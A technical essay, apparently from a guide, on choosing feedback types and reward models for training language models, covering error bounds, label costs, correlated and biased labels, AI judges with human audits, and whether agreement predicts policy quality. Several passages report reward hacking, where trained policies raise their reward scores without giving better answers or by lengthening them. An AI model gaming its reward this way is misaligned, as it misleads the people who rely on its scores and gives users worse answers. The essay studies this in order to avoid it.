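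Suppose that, over many training samples of 600 labels each, comparison models have an average rate of agreement with people 0.03 higher than that of rating models. Suppose the rates for each type have a standard deviation of 0.03. By the normal approximation, a single rating model will be better than a single comparison model about 24% of the time. In such a case, more test labels would help the developer see that this rating model is better, but not that comparisons are usually the better type of feedback.

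The developer can address this by training several models for each type of feedback, each on new labels, and averaging their agreement rates. Five runs on 600 labels for each of three types would take 9,000 labels, three times the budget. The developer could instead divide the original 1,800 training labels among the 15 runs, but each model would then learn from only 120 labels, and the type that does best with 120 may not do best with 600. Repeating the training on the same labels from different random starting points needs no extra labels, but it misses the variation that comes from the choice of labels.

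Hoeffding's inequality can also bound the error in choosing a type. If every run has its own training and test labels, each run's measured agreement rate counts as one independent score between 0 and 1. For three types and a gap of 0.08 between their averages, an error bound of 0.05 takes 577 runs per type, or more than a million training labels in all. The inequality requires so many runs because it allows the rates to vary anywhere between 0 and 1. If their standard deviation were known to be only 0.03, two runs per type would be enough by a normal approximation that accounts only for chance variation in training. But the developer would need more runs to estimate the standard deviation.

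Repeated runs also take computing time. Metz and colleagues needed 10 to 30 minutes to fit one reward model and about an hour to train a policy in one of the movement environments. They estimate that repeating all their experiments would take about 500 hours on a machine with four GPUs. A program produced their labels, so labeling required only computing time.

### When learning curves cross

The type of feedback that is best at one training size $t$ may not be best at another. In the invented example below, the agreement rate is $0.76-0.5/\sqrt t$ for demonstrations and $0.82-4/\sqrt t$ for comparisons.

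| Training labels | Demonstrations | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.725 | 0.537 |
| 600 | 0.740 | 0.657 |
| 3,000 | 0.751 | 0.747 |
| 10,000 | 0.755 | 0.780 |

Demonstrations lead by about 0.08 at 600 labels, but comparisons overtake them at about 3,400. A developer who chose demonstrations after a test at 600 labels and then bought 10,000 would end up with the worse type of feedback. The bound from the test would have been correct, but it would have applied only to models trained on 600 labels.

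Metz and colleagues found signs of this kind of change when they reduced the number of labels. Comparisons held up relatively well, while ratings and descriptions became noticeably worse. The researchers warn that even for the smaller sets, they calculated the rating scales and groups of situations from all the data, so the test may not show how these types of feedback would do if a developer had collected only a few labels.

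Without buying more labels, the developer can check whether the learning curves might cross by also training each model on 200 and 400 of its 600 labels. In the example, demonstrations lead by 0.19 at 200 labels but by only 0.08 at 600. That would be a reason to doubt that they will still lead at 10,000, although three points are too few to predict reliably where the curves will cross.

### When labels have different prices

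If the types of feedback cost different amounts, the developer has a budget in money and should compare what the same sum buys. Suppose a comparison or rating costs \$1 and a demonstration costs \$5. Spending \$600 on each type buys 600 comparisons, 600 ratings and 120 demonstrations. Training all three models on 600 labels each would cost \$4,200 and show which type is best per label.

The error bound depends only on the number of test comparisons. At \$1 per comparison, the remaining \$1,200 buys 1,200 comparisons, and the bound is 0.043 for a gap of 0.08. If the test needs experts who charge \$4 per comparison, the same money buys 300, and the bound rises to 0.77.

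In *Learning with a Budget*, Li and Cheung (2026) study best-arm identification when each pull uses up a limited resource, such as money or time. Their method, Successive Halving with Resource Rationing (SH-RR), is a version of Sequential Halving that gives every round an equal share of each resource. In each round, it samples the remaining candidates in turn until the share is nearly gone, then carries anything left over into the next round.

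With one resource and fixed costs, let $C$ be the budget and let $d_{(1)} \ge d_{(2)} \ge \dots$ be the costs per pull, from most to least expensive. Li and Cheung measure the difficulty of the problem by

$$H = \max_{k\ge2}\frac{d_{(1)}+\dots+d_{(k)}}{\Delta_{(k)}^2},$$

where $\Delta_{(k)}$ is the gap of the candidate ranked $k$. They prove that

$$P(\text{selection error}) \le 2K\log_2 K\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{C}{4\lceil\log_2K\rceil H}\right).$$

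If every pull costs 1, $H$ equals the earlier measure $H_2$, which is 800 for A to D. If three of those candidates cost 0.25 per pull, $H$ falls to 500 whichever candidate still costs 1, because the formula assumes the worst match between costs and gaps. Li and Cheung show that their guarantee cannot in general avoid this assumption. They also construct problems on which no method can improve on SH-RR by more than constants and a logarithmic factor.

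Unpredictable costs can make the choice harder. Suppose each pull costs 1 with probability 0.01 and nothing otherwise, perhaps because a few labels need an expensive second opinion. The average cost is 0.01, but the formula for random costs uses about 0.68 instead, to allow for a run of expensive pulls. In a simulation with two candidates, Li and Cheung found that random costs of this kind always led to more errors than fixed costs with the same average.

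To use SH-RR for types of feedback, a developer would have to treat each complete training run and its test as one pull. Adding labels to a growing training set would not work, because each addition would change the model's true mean. With three types, a gap of 0.08 and runs that use equal shares of the budget, the bound on the error probability falls to 0.05 only after nearly 20,000 runs. The method may work with far fewer runs, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

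### Choosing one type or mixing several

The developer can mix types of feedback, which may be better than using only one if different types are useful at different stages of training. For example, suppose eight reward functions are equally plausible and people make no mistakes. A comparison has two possible answers, so even a well-chosen one may leave four candidates. A demonstration may leave only two. If the same behaviour is best under both remaining functions, another demonstration of the same task cannot separate them, but a comparison between two worse behaviours might.

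Jeon and colleagues propose choosing the type whose next label is expected to give the most information about the reward function $r$:

$$\text{information gain} = E\!\left[\log\frac{P(c\mid r)}{P(c)}\right].$$

Here $P(c)$ is the probability of the person's choice, averaged over all the reward functions that remain plausible. The gain is high if different reward functions predict different choices. Jeon and colleagues note that the rule can also take the cost of each type into account.

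The researchers tested a simpler version that chose the label expected to rule out the most reward functions. A simulated person gave error-free demonstrations and comparisons in four grid worlds, and they tested the learned rewards in four others. On average over 50 true reward functions, with ten labels each, demonstrations were more useful at first and comparisons later. Using both types led to better behaviour than demonstrations alone and needed fewer labels than comparisons alone.

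*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal. With five labels of each type, demonstrations narrowed the possible reward functions the most and emergency stops the least. With unlimited labels, comparisons narrowed them the most, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops. The researchers prove that comparisons come first with unlimited labels because a comparison can rank any two behaviours, while a demonstration ranks the best behaviour only against others with the same starting point.

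They also designed a teaching method, HSCOT, that first selects informative environments and then informative labels within them. They tested it on two sets of 50 grid worlds, holding out ten worlds in each set, and repeated the experiment ten times. When each type of feedback was used alone, HSCOT brought the loss in the held-out worlds to zero or close to it, while the same number of labels spread at random left a larger loss. Careful selection within a type therefore mattered more than the choice of type, and mixing types could add little because single types left little loss to remove. But the teacher used the true reward function to pick the labels, which a developer cannot do because the true reward function is unknown.

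Metz and colleagues got mixed results from combining feedback types. They put the outputs of all six reward models on a common scale and averaged them. The combination matched the best single type in one movement environment, HalfCheetah, but did no better than the average single type in another, Walker2d. In earlier trials, combinations that left out corrections, the weakest type there, did better.

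A related choice is which teacher to ask for feedback. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) studies teachers who give the same type of feedback but differ in accuracy and price. At each step, the Active Teacher Selection (ATS) method either acts on what it has learned or pays a teacher for a comparison. It simulates possible futures to estimate which option will bring the most reward after costs.

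Freedman and colleagues tested ATS on 20 simulated tasks, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps each. A program had to recommend conferences to a student and could ask three professors which kinds of paper were more relevant. ATS earned more reward than methods that asked questions only during a fixed opening period, and choosing the professor worked better than asking one at random. The first comparison favours ATS because the fixed methods always asked the middle professor, whose accuracy setting was $\beta=0.01$. If two kinds of paper differ by 2 points in relevance, that professor picks the more relevant one only 50.5% of the time.

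In a second simulation, the teachers were three tests for COVID-19, priced at \$1.20, \$42 and \$62, and the aims were to find the best vaccine and keep infections low. Only ATS did well on both aims. A method that vaccinated at every step and never tested earned slightly more reward, but it did not learn which vaccine was best. Freedman and colleagues say that ATS would need approximations to work with neural-network reward models, because it tracks the probability of every possible set of values.

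A developer comparing three types of feedback can also test a mixture without buying more labels. The 1,800 training labels from the worked example can train a fourth model on all three types, and the same 1,200 comparisons can test it. If the best of the four models leads the others by at least 0.08, adding the fourth raises the error bound only from 0.043 to 0.064. If the mixed model wins, mixing would be the best use of the labels already bought. The win would not show that mixing is better for a given number of labels, because the mixed model has three times as many training labels as each of the others.

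## When can a small error bound still go with a bad choice?

A small error bound can still go with a bad choice when labels are correlated, when the developer stops collecting them at a favourable moment, or when the labels don't measure what the developer wants. For example, when annotators share a bias, the calculated bound can be close to zero while the rule picks the wrong model almost every time. The bounds also cover only how often a reward model agrees with people, and the one that agrees most often does not always train the best policy.

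### Labels that share a prompt or an annotator

Collecting labels in batches is often cheaper. A developer might take ten labelled pairs from each prompt, or give one annotator 200 pairs to judge. Scores from the same batch tend to be similar, because a confusing prompt can cause a reward model to get all ten pairs wrong.

Suppose each prompt supplies $c$ scores with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two scores from the same prompt have correlation $\rho$. The sum of one prompt's scores then has variance $c\sigma^2 + c(c-1)\rho\sigma^2$, so the average of $n$ scores has variance

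$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big[1+(c-1)\rho\big].$$

Statisticians call the factor in brackets the design effect, and dividing $n$ by it gives the effective sample size. With ten labels per prompt and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so 4,000 labels carry as much information as about 1,430 independent ones.

If A to D each have 1,000 such labels, the normal approximation gives an error probability of about 0.07, up from 0.006. This is still below the Hoeffding bound of 0.082, which is loose enough to hold despite that much correlation. With 20 labels per prompt, the error probability rises to about 0.14, so a developer who quoted 0.082 would understate it.

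Putting the effective sample size into Hoeffding's formula gives an estimate, not a guarantee, because that number describes only the variance. Hoeffding's guarantee still depends on the number of independent prompts. With 100 prompts per candidate, it shows that the chance of B beating A is at most 0.78. If the developer knows the correlation, applying Bernstein's inequality to each prompt's average score lowers this bound to 0.38.

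Even a small correlation matters when the batches are large. If 20 annotators judge 200 pairs each and the correlation within an annotator's scores is 0.02, the 4,000 labels give about as much information as 800 independent ones. The effective sample size stays below $20/0.02 = 1{,}000$ no matter how many more pairs these 20 people judge, so the developer would have to hire more annotators to exceed that limit. Sharing labels between candidates may help, because the error then depends on the correlation between *differences* in the candidates' scores, and a hard prompt often lowers both scores, so its effect partly cancels.

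Panels of AI judges, which are language models prompted to pick the better answer, have the same problem. If three judges are each right 75% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 84% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the figure falls to 77% under a standard model of correlated votes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested such a model on panels drawn from a single AI judge. Predictions that assumed independence missed the panels' accuracy by a median of 7.8 percentage points on one test set and 9.3 on another. Allowing for the correlation cut these median errors to 0.8 and 0.4 points.

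### Stopping when the leader looks good

A developer might plan to collect 1,000 labels per candidate but check the results after every 100 and stop as soon as the leader's advantage looks convincing. Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated in 1969 that if two options are equal, ten equally spaced checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have about a 19% chance of producing at least one. With unlimited labels and checks, a false alarm would eventually be certain.

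The bound still holds if the developer looks at the results early but collects all 1,000 labels regardless. It fails only if the developer uses the results to decide when to stop.

The simplest valid alternative is to plan the checks in advance and divide the allowed probability of error among them. With two candidates and ten checks, each check is allowed an error probability of 0.005 instead of 0.05. Detecting the same gap at the last check takes 77% more labels as a result. Group-sequential designs, which medical researchers use for clinical trials, need fewer labels because they account for the overlap between checks, though they usually rely on a normal approximation. Successive Rejects, which fixes the lengths of its phases in advance, is also valid.

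A developer who wants the option to stop at any time can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true mean simultaneously with a stated probability. In *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) build one by dividing the possible sample sizes into blocks, each about twice as long as the one before, and giving later blocks smaller shares of the permitted error. After 1,000 scores between 0 and 1, their 95% interval extends 0.066 on each side of the sample mean, compared with 0.043 for Hoeffding's interval with a single planned check. Their interval is wider because the guarantee must hold at every sample size, although they say that a smoother construction would be less conservative.

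Some stopping rules aim to estimate each model's performance precisely rather than to pick the best model. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes optstop, a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute that ends part of an evaluation once the estimated range for a model's performance is narrow enough or has stopped changing. In tests on public benchmarks, it skipped 57% to 97% of the planned trials without affecting the score estimates. Those estimates may be precise enough to publish, but two reward models can both have narrow ranges that overlap, so the rule does not limit the chance of choosing the worse one.

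### Random mistakes and shared bias

Suppose annotators pick the wrong answer by accident with probability $\eta$, whatever the pair. A candidate with a true agreement rate of $\mu$ then has an observed rate of

$$(1-\eta)\mu + \eta(1-\mu) = \eta + (1-2\eta)\mu.$$

Every gap is multiplied by $1-2\eta$. With $\eta = 0.2$, A's rate falls from 0.75 to 0.65 and B's from 0.70 to 0.62, so the gap between them falls from 0.05 to 0.03. The number of labels needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so it rises by a factor of $1/0.6^2$, or about 2.8. With 4,000 labels split equally among A to D, the error bound rises from 0.082 to 0.43, and bringing it back to 0.082 takes about 11,100 labels in total.

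Random mistakes leave the candidates in the same order as long as $\eta$ is below one half, so more labels solve the problem. But the mistakes change what a tolerance means. If the developer can guarantee a candidate within 0.064 of the best observed rate, its true rate is only guaranteed to be within $0.064/0.6$, or about 0.107, of the best true rate.

A bias that annotators share is worse. Suppose that on 10% of pairs the shorter answer is better, but every annotator chooses the longer one. On these pairs, A prefers the better answer 80% of the time and B only 30%. On all other pairs, both prefer the better answer about 74% of the time. Overall, A scores 0.75 and B 0.70 when measured against the better answers, but A scores 0.69 and B 0.74 when measured against the annotators' labels.

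In this example, B is the wrong choice but has the higher mean in the population that the labels come from, so more labels make choosing B more certain. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of choosing A to 0.082 with 1,000 labels for each candidate, and to less than 0.0001 with 4,000 each.

More generally, let $b$ be the largest amount by which bias can move any candidate's mean. Two means can move in opposite directions, so a choice within $\varepsilon$ of the best on the biased scale is guaranteed only to be within $\varepsilon + 2b$ on the true one. More labels of the same kind reduce $\varepsilon$ but not $2b$. A majority vote doesn't reduce the bias either, because the annotators agree. The developer needs a different source of evidence, such as judgments from experts who reassess a random sample of the same pairs under better conditions.

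### Using AI judges with human audits

AI judges are cheaper than human annotators but have systematic biases. Ao and colleagues give illustrative prices of \$0.01 for an AI score and \$0.20 for a human review. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tested eight AI judges on a set of comparisons called LLMBar. The weakest judge changed its verdict 32% of the time when the two answers swapped places, and the strongest group did so 12% to 15% of the time. Adding harmless padding to an answer also affected the weaker judges more, though no judge was free of bias.

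Whether this spoils a comparison depends on whether the judge treats the candidates alike. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) analyses a judge that passes or fails each output. Let $p$ be the true pass rate, $s$ the share of good outputs that the judge passes, and $f$ the share of bad outputs that it fails. The observed pass rate is

$$sp + (1-f)(1-p).$$

If $s$ and $f$ are the same for both candidates, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by $s+f-1$. With $s=f=1-\eta$, this is the factor $1-2\eta$ again. If $s$ or $f$ differs between the candidates, the observed order can be the reverse of the true order. Suppose A's true pass rate is 0.75 and B's is 0.70. The judge passes 90% of A's good outputs and fails 80% of its bad ones, but it passes 95% of B's good outputs and fails 70% of its bad ones. The observed pass rates are then 0.725 for A and 0.755 for B.

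Ao and colleagues prove that collecting more AI scores cannot rule this out. Their argument compares two possible worlds in which an AI judge gives A an average score of 0.80 and B an average of 0.75. In the first world the judge is accurate, so A is better. In the second, it overrates A by 0.10, so B is better. The developer cannot observe any difference between the two worlds, so any selection method picks A with the same probability $q$ in both. Its error probability is $1-q$ in the first world and at least $q$ in the second. One of these must be at least one half, however many scores the developer collects.

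A developer could try to estimate the judge's bias by including it in a statistical model of the verdicts. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that, in the model it studies, the verdicts alone are not enough to separate an answer's quality from the judge's bias towards that answer. The size of the correction then comes from the analyst's starting assumptions. Position bias is an exception, because the developer can measure it by showing the judge the same pair of answers in both orders.

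Human audits supply the missing information. Let $F_t$ be a candidate's score on item $t$ according to the AI judge and $Y_t$ its score according to a person. The true mean is the average of $F$ plus the average of $Y-F$. The developer observes every $F_t$ but only some of the $Y_t$, and Ao and colleagues estimate the true mean by

$$\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^N\left[F_t + \frac{a_t}{\pi_t}(Y_t-F_t)\right],$$

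where $a_t$ is 1 if a person audits item $t$ and 0 if not, and $\pi_t$ is the probability of an audit. If an item has a one-in-four chance of an audit, its correction counts four times when an audit happens. On average, each item's correction therefore counts once.

The weights matter because a developer will usually want to audit the doubtful cases. Suppose half the pairs are easy, with an agreement rate of 0.9, and half are hard, with a rate of 0.6, so the true rate is 0.75. If people audit 10% of the easy pairs and 50% of the hard ones, the plain average of the audited scores approaches 0.65, not 0.75, as audits accumulate. Weighting each audited score by the inverse of its audit probability removes this bias. The developer must record every probability, give every item some chance of an audit, and not let the decision to audit depend on the unseen human verdict.

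How many human labels this saves depends on the judge. If every item has the same audit probability $\pi$, one corrected score has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) + \left(\frac1\pi-1\right)E\big[(Y-F)^2\big].$$

Suppose the developer audits one pair in ten for A, whose human-label variance is 0.1875. Compared with using no AI judge, the developer needs 42% fewer human labels for the same precision if the judge and people choose differently on 10% of pairs, but 54% more if they differ on 30%. The judge saves labels only when they differ on less than 18.75% of pairs. In the 2024 data of Frick and colleagues, even the best AI judges matched voters on less than 69% of pairs. Newer judges may do better, but disagreement among people limits how well any judge can do. Ao and colleagues also give a version that uses earlier audits to learn how much weight to give the AI score, which protects against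 a poor judge.

PP-LUCB, the selection method from Ao and colleagues, keeps sampling until the confidence interval for the leading option lies above all the others. It can concentrate audits where the judge is least reliable. In an earlier version of the paper, they tested it on choosing a model to classify customer-support tickets. It found the best model in all 40 trials and cut the cost of auditing by about 90%. Forty successes are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7%. Ticket categories also have clearer right answers than preferences between two essays, so the saving for reward models could be much smaller. The audits determine which option counts as best, so any bias the human auditors share would remain.

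### Does agreement predict a good policy?

Even unbiased labels measure how well a reward model ranks pairs, while the developer usually wants one that trains a good policy. In September 2024, Frick and colleagues ran one of the few real-user tests of the link between ranking accuracy and policy quality. They had the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each of nine reward models then selected its top-ranked answer to every prompt, along with a lower-ranked one for contrast. The researchers trained a policy on each reward model's selections using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones.

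Visitors to Chatbot Arena then compared the nine policies. Of the measures the researchers tried, agreement with human preferences best predicted how the policies ranked, with a reported correlation of 0.77. Scores on the original RewardBench, an older benchmark, correlated negatively with the results. Four of the nine policies scored slightly lower than the language model they started from, though the differences were within the margin of error.

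With only nine reward models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, by a standard approximation. The researchers also picked the best of many measures after seeing the results, which tends to inflate its correlation. They warn that their findings apply only to one starting model and to DPO, which trains on a fixed set of answers. Under other methods, the policy keeps producing new answers for the reward model to score, and so has more chances to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

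Malik and colleagues used RewardBench 2 to study one of these methods, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). They describe the benchmark as a helpful signal for PPO but a stronger one for choosing among finished answers. Even with a high-scoring reward model, performance could drop significantly if the reward model and the policy came from different families of language model. The best reward model on the benchmark may therefore be a poor choice for a particular policy.

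### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Agreement depends only on the order of the scores, but training also depends on how far apart they are. Methods such as PPO raise the probability of answers that score above the policy's current average and lower the probability of the rest. If the reward model gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to produce, the scores have little effect on the policy.

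Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, make this precise. They define reward variance as the variance of a reward model's scores over the policy's own answers to a prompt. This is different from the variance of agreement scores, which a developer would like to be small. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

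$$(\text{reward variance})^{-1/3}.$$

Cutting the reward variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer, even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly.

To test the theory, the researchers trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters using six reward models. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of people's true preferences because human judgements would have been expensive. Five of the six reward models learned from different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from a public dataset. The sixth was artificial. It ranked answers exactly as ArmoRM did, but its scores were closer together. The researchers put all the reward models on a common scale before training. The table shows how well each property predicted the true improvement after one pass through the training prompts.

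| Property of the reward model | Correlation with true improvement |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Agreement on the policy's own answers | −0.28 |
| Agreement on the public dataset | −0.51 |
| Reward variance and agreement combined | 0.94 |

The perfectly accurate reward model with squeezed scores trained the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones did. Including this artificial model accounts for much of the negative correlations, and Razin and colleagues note that accuracy is not always such a poor predictor. They also found that accuracy mattered more in longer training. Policies trained with inaccurate reward models stopped improving sooner, and sometimes got worse through reward hacking, which means learning to earn high scores without giving better answers.

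In a second experiment, they trained several language models with four publicly available reward models, and the best reward model varied from one language model to another. One of the four had the highest reward variance throughout and produced the largest rise in its own scores, but it was inaccurate, so the true reward did not rise to match. A developer should therefore check both accuracy and reward variance. Measuring reward variance requires only a sample of the policy's answers, with no human labels.

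### Newer tests

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 13 reward models and four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. They trained each combination three times and again used ArmoRM in place of people. The rank correlation between agreement and true improvement was below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative. With only 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.4 could easily be due to chance.

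They explain part of this by showing that some mistakes do no harm and others help. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. If the policy produces the mediocre answer far more often than the best one, training first concentrates on the mediocre answer and can stay there for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 has a lower agreement rate, but it speeds up training because the policy moves directly to the best answer.

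Shang and colleagues therefore tried a modified agreement rate, which doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the worse answers still score below the policy's average. To compare the two measures, they calculated how much of the largest available improvement a developer would lose by training with the reward model that scored highest on each. This loss is a form of simple regret, measured on policies instead of agreement rates. The modified measure usually correlated more strongly with true improvement and had lower regret, but its correlation also stayed below 0.4.

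Their results look much worse for agreement than the 0.77 correlation that Frick and colleagues found, but the two studies differ in almost everything, including the training method, the language models, the reward models, and whether real people judged the outcome. Neither correlation is likely to apply directly to a new project.

Direct comparisons of a few reward models also show that high agreement with labels does not guarantee a good policy. *R-Align* (2026) compares two reward models that write out their reasoning and have similar benchmark accuracy. An 8-billion-parameter policy improved steadily when trained with one of them. When the same policy was trained with the other, its reward-model scores kept rising while its performance on general, science, coding and instruction-following tests collapsed. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) likewise reports that a higher RewardBench score did not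 necessarily give a better policy and that vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more. Its 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to make answers longer, while its 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable.

### Picking the best of several answers

Agreement is a better guide when the developer uses the reward model without further training. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes $N$ answers to a prompt and the reward model picks one. The choice depends only on the order of the scores, so moving the scores closer together without reordering them doesn't change which answer is picked. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling.

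The experiments mostly found that reward models with higher benchmark scores also give better results in use. Malik and colleagues found a strong correlation between scores on RewardBench 2 and best-of-N results. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports that reward models with higher scores on its benchmark gave larger best-of-N gains on coding and mathematics problems. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, claims that its scores correlate more strongly with both best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do.

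An average agreement rate can still mislead when $N$ is large. A reward model may order most pairs correctly but badly overrate one rare type of answer, which will seldom appear among four answers but often among hundreds. Frick and colleagues saw signs of this on a set of programming problems, where many reward models picked worse answers as the number of samples grew towards 32.

The source of the test pairs also matters. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high agreement on the public dataset but low agreement on the policy's own answers worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking.

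### Choosing by the policies themselves

Instead of relying on agreement, the developer can train a policy with each candidate and compare the policies. Training every policy to the end takes a lot of compute, so Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) treat the choice as a bandit problem. Their method, Online Reward Selection and Policy Optimization (ORSO), keeps a separate policy for each candidate reward function. At each step, it selects one candidate, trains that candidate's policy a little further, and measures how well the policy now does the real task. The result helps determine which policy to train next.

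These scores differ from agreement scores because the policy changes between measurements. A policy's average score over its training run describes how good it has been so far, but the developer wants to know how good it will be at the end. As with types of feedback, the learning curves can cross, so a method that drops the weakest candidate early could drop the eventual winner.

ORSO can use several rules for dividing the training time. The one with a guarantee stops training a weaker candidate once its accumulated losses match those of the best. The proof assumes that one candidate has the highest cumulative reward at every stage and that its average keeps improving, so it doesn't cover cases where a candidate starts slowly and later overtakes the others. The researchers suggest rules that explore more widely if early results are a poor guide to later ones.

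In tests of ORSO on simulated robots, GPT-4 wrote the candidate reward functions. Within a fixed training budget, ORSO's policies performed 56% better on average than those from methods such as EUREKA, which train with every candidate for equally long. They were about as good as policies trained with expert-designed reward functions, and ORSO used up to eight times less computing.

These savings depend on the simulator, which can measure performance on the task automatically. A developer training a chatbot would have to ask people to compare the policies' answers. Each policy produces its own answers, so the developer can no longer use one label to score every candidate, and the labels go out of date as training continues.

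A compromise is to use shared labels to narrow the candidates to two reward models, train a policy with each, and use the remaining labels to compare the two policies directly. If people prefer the better policy's answers 53% of the time, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of choosing the worse policy to 0.027 with 2,000 comparisons. The two best policies of Frick and colleagues were closer, at seven points apart on Chatbot Arena's scale, which corresponds to a preference of about 51%. With that preference, reducing the bound to 0.05 takes about 15,000 comparisons.
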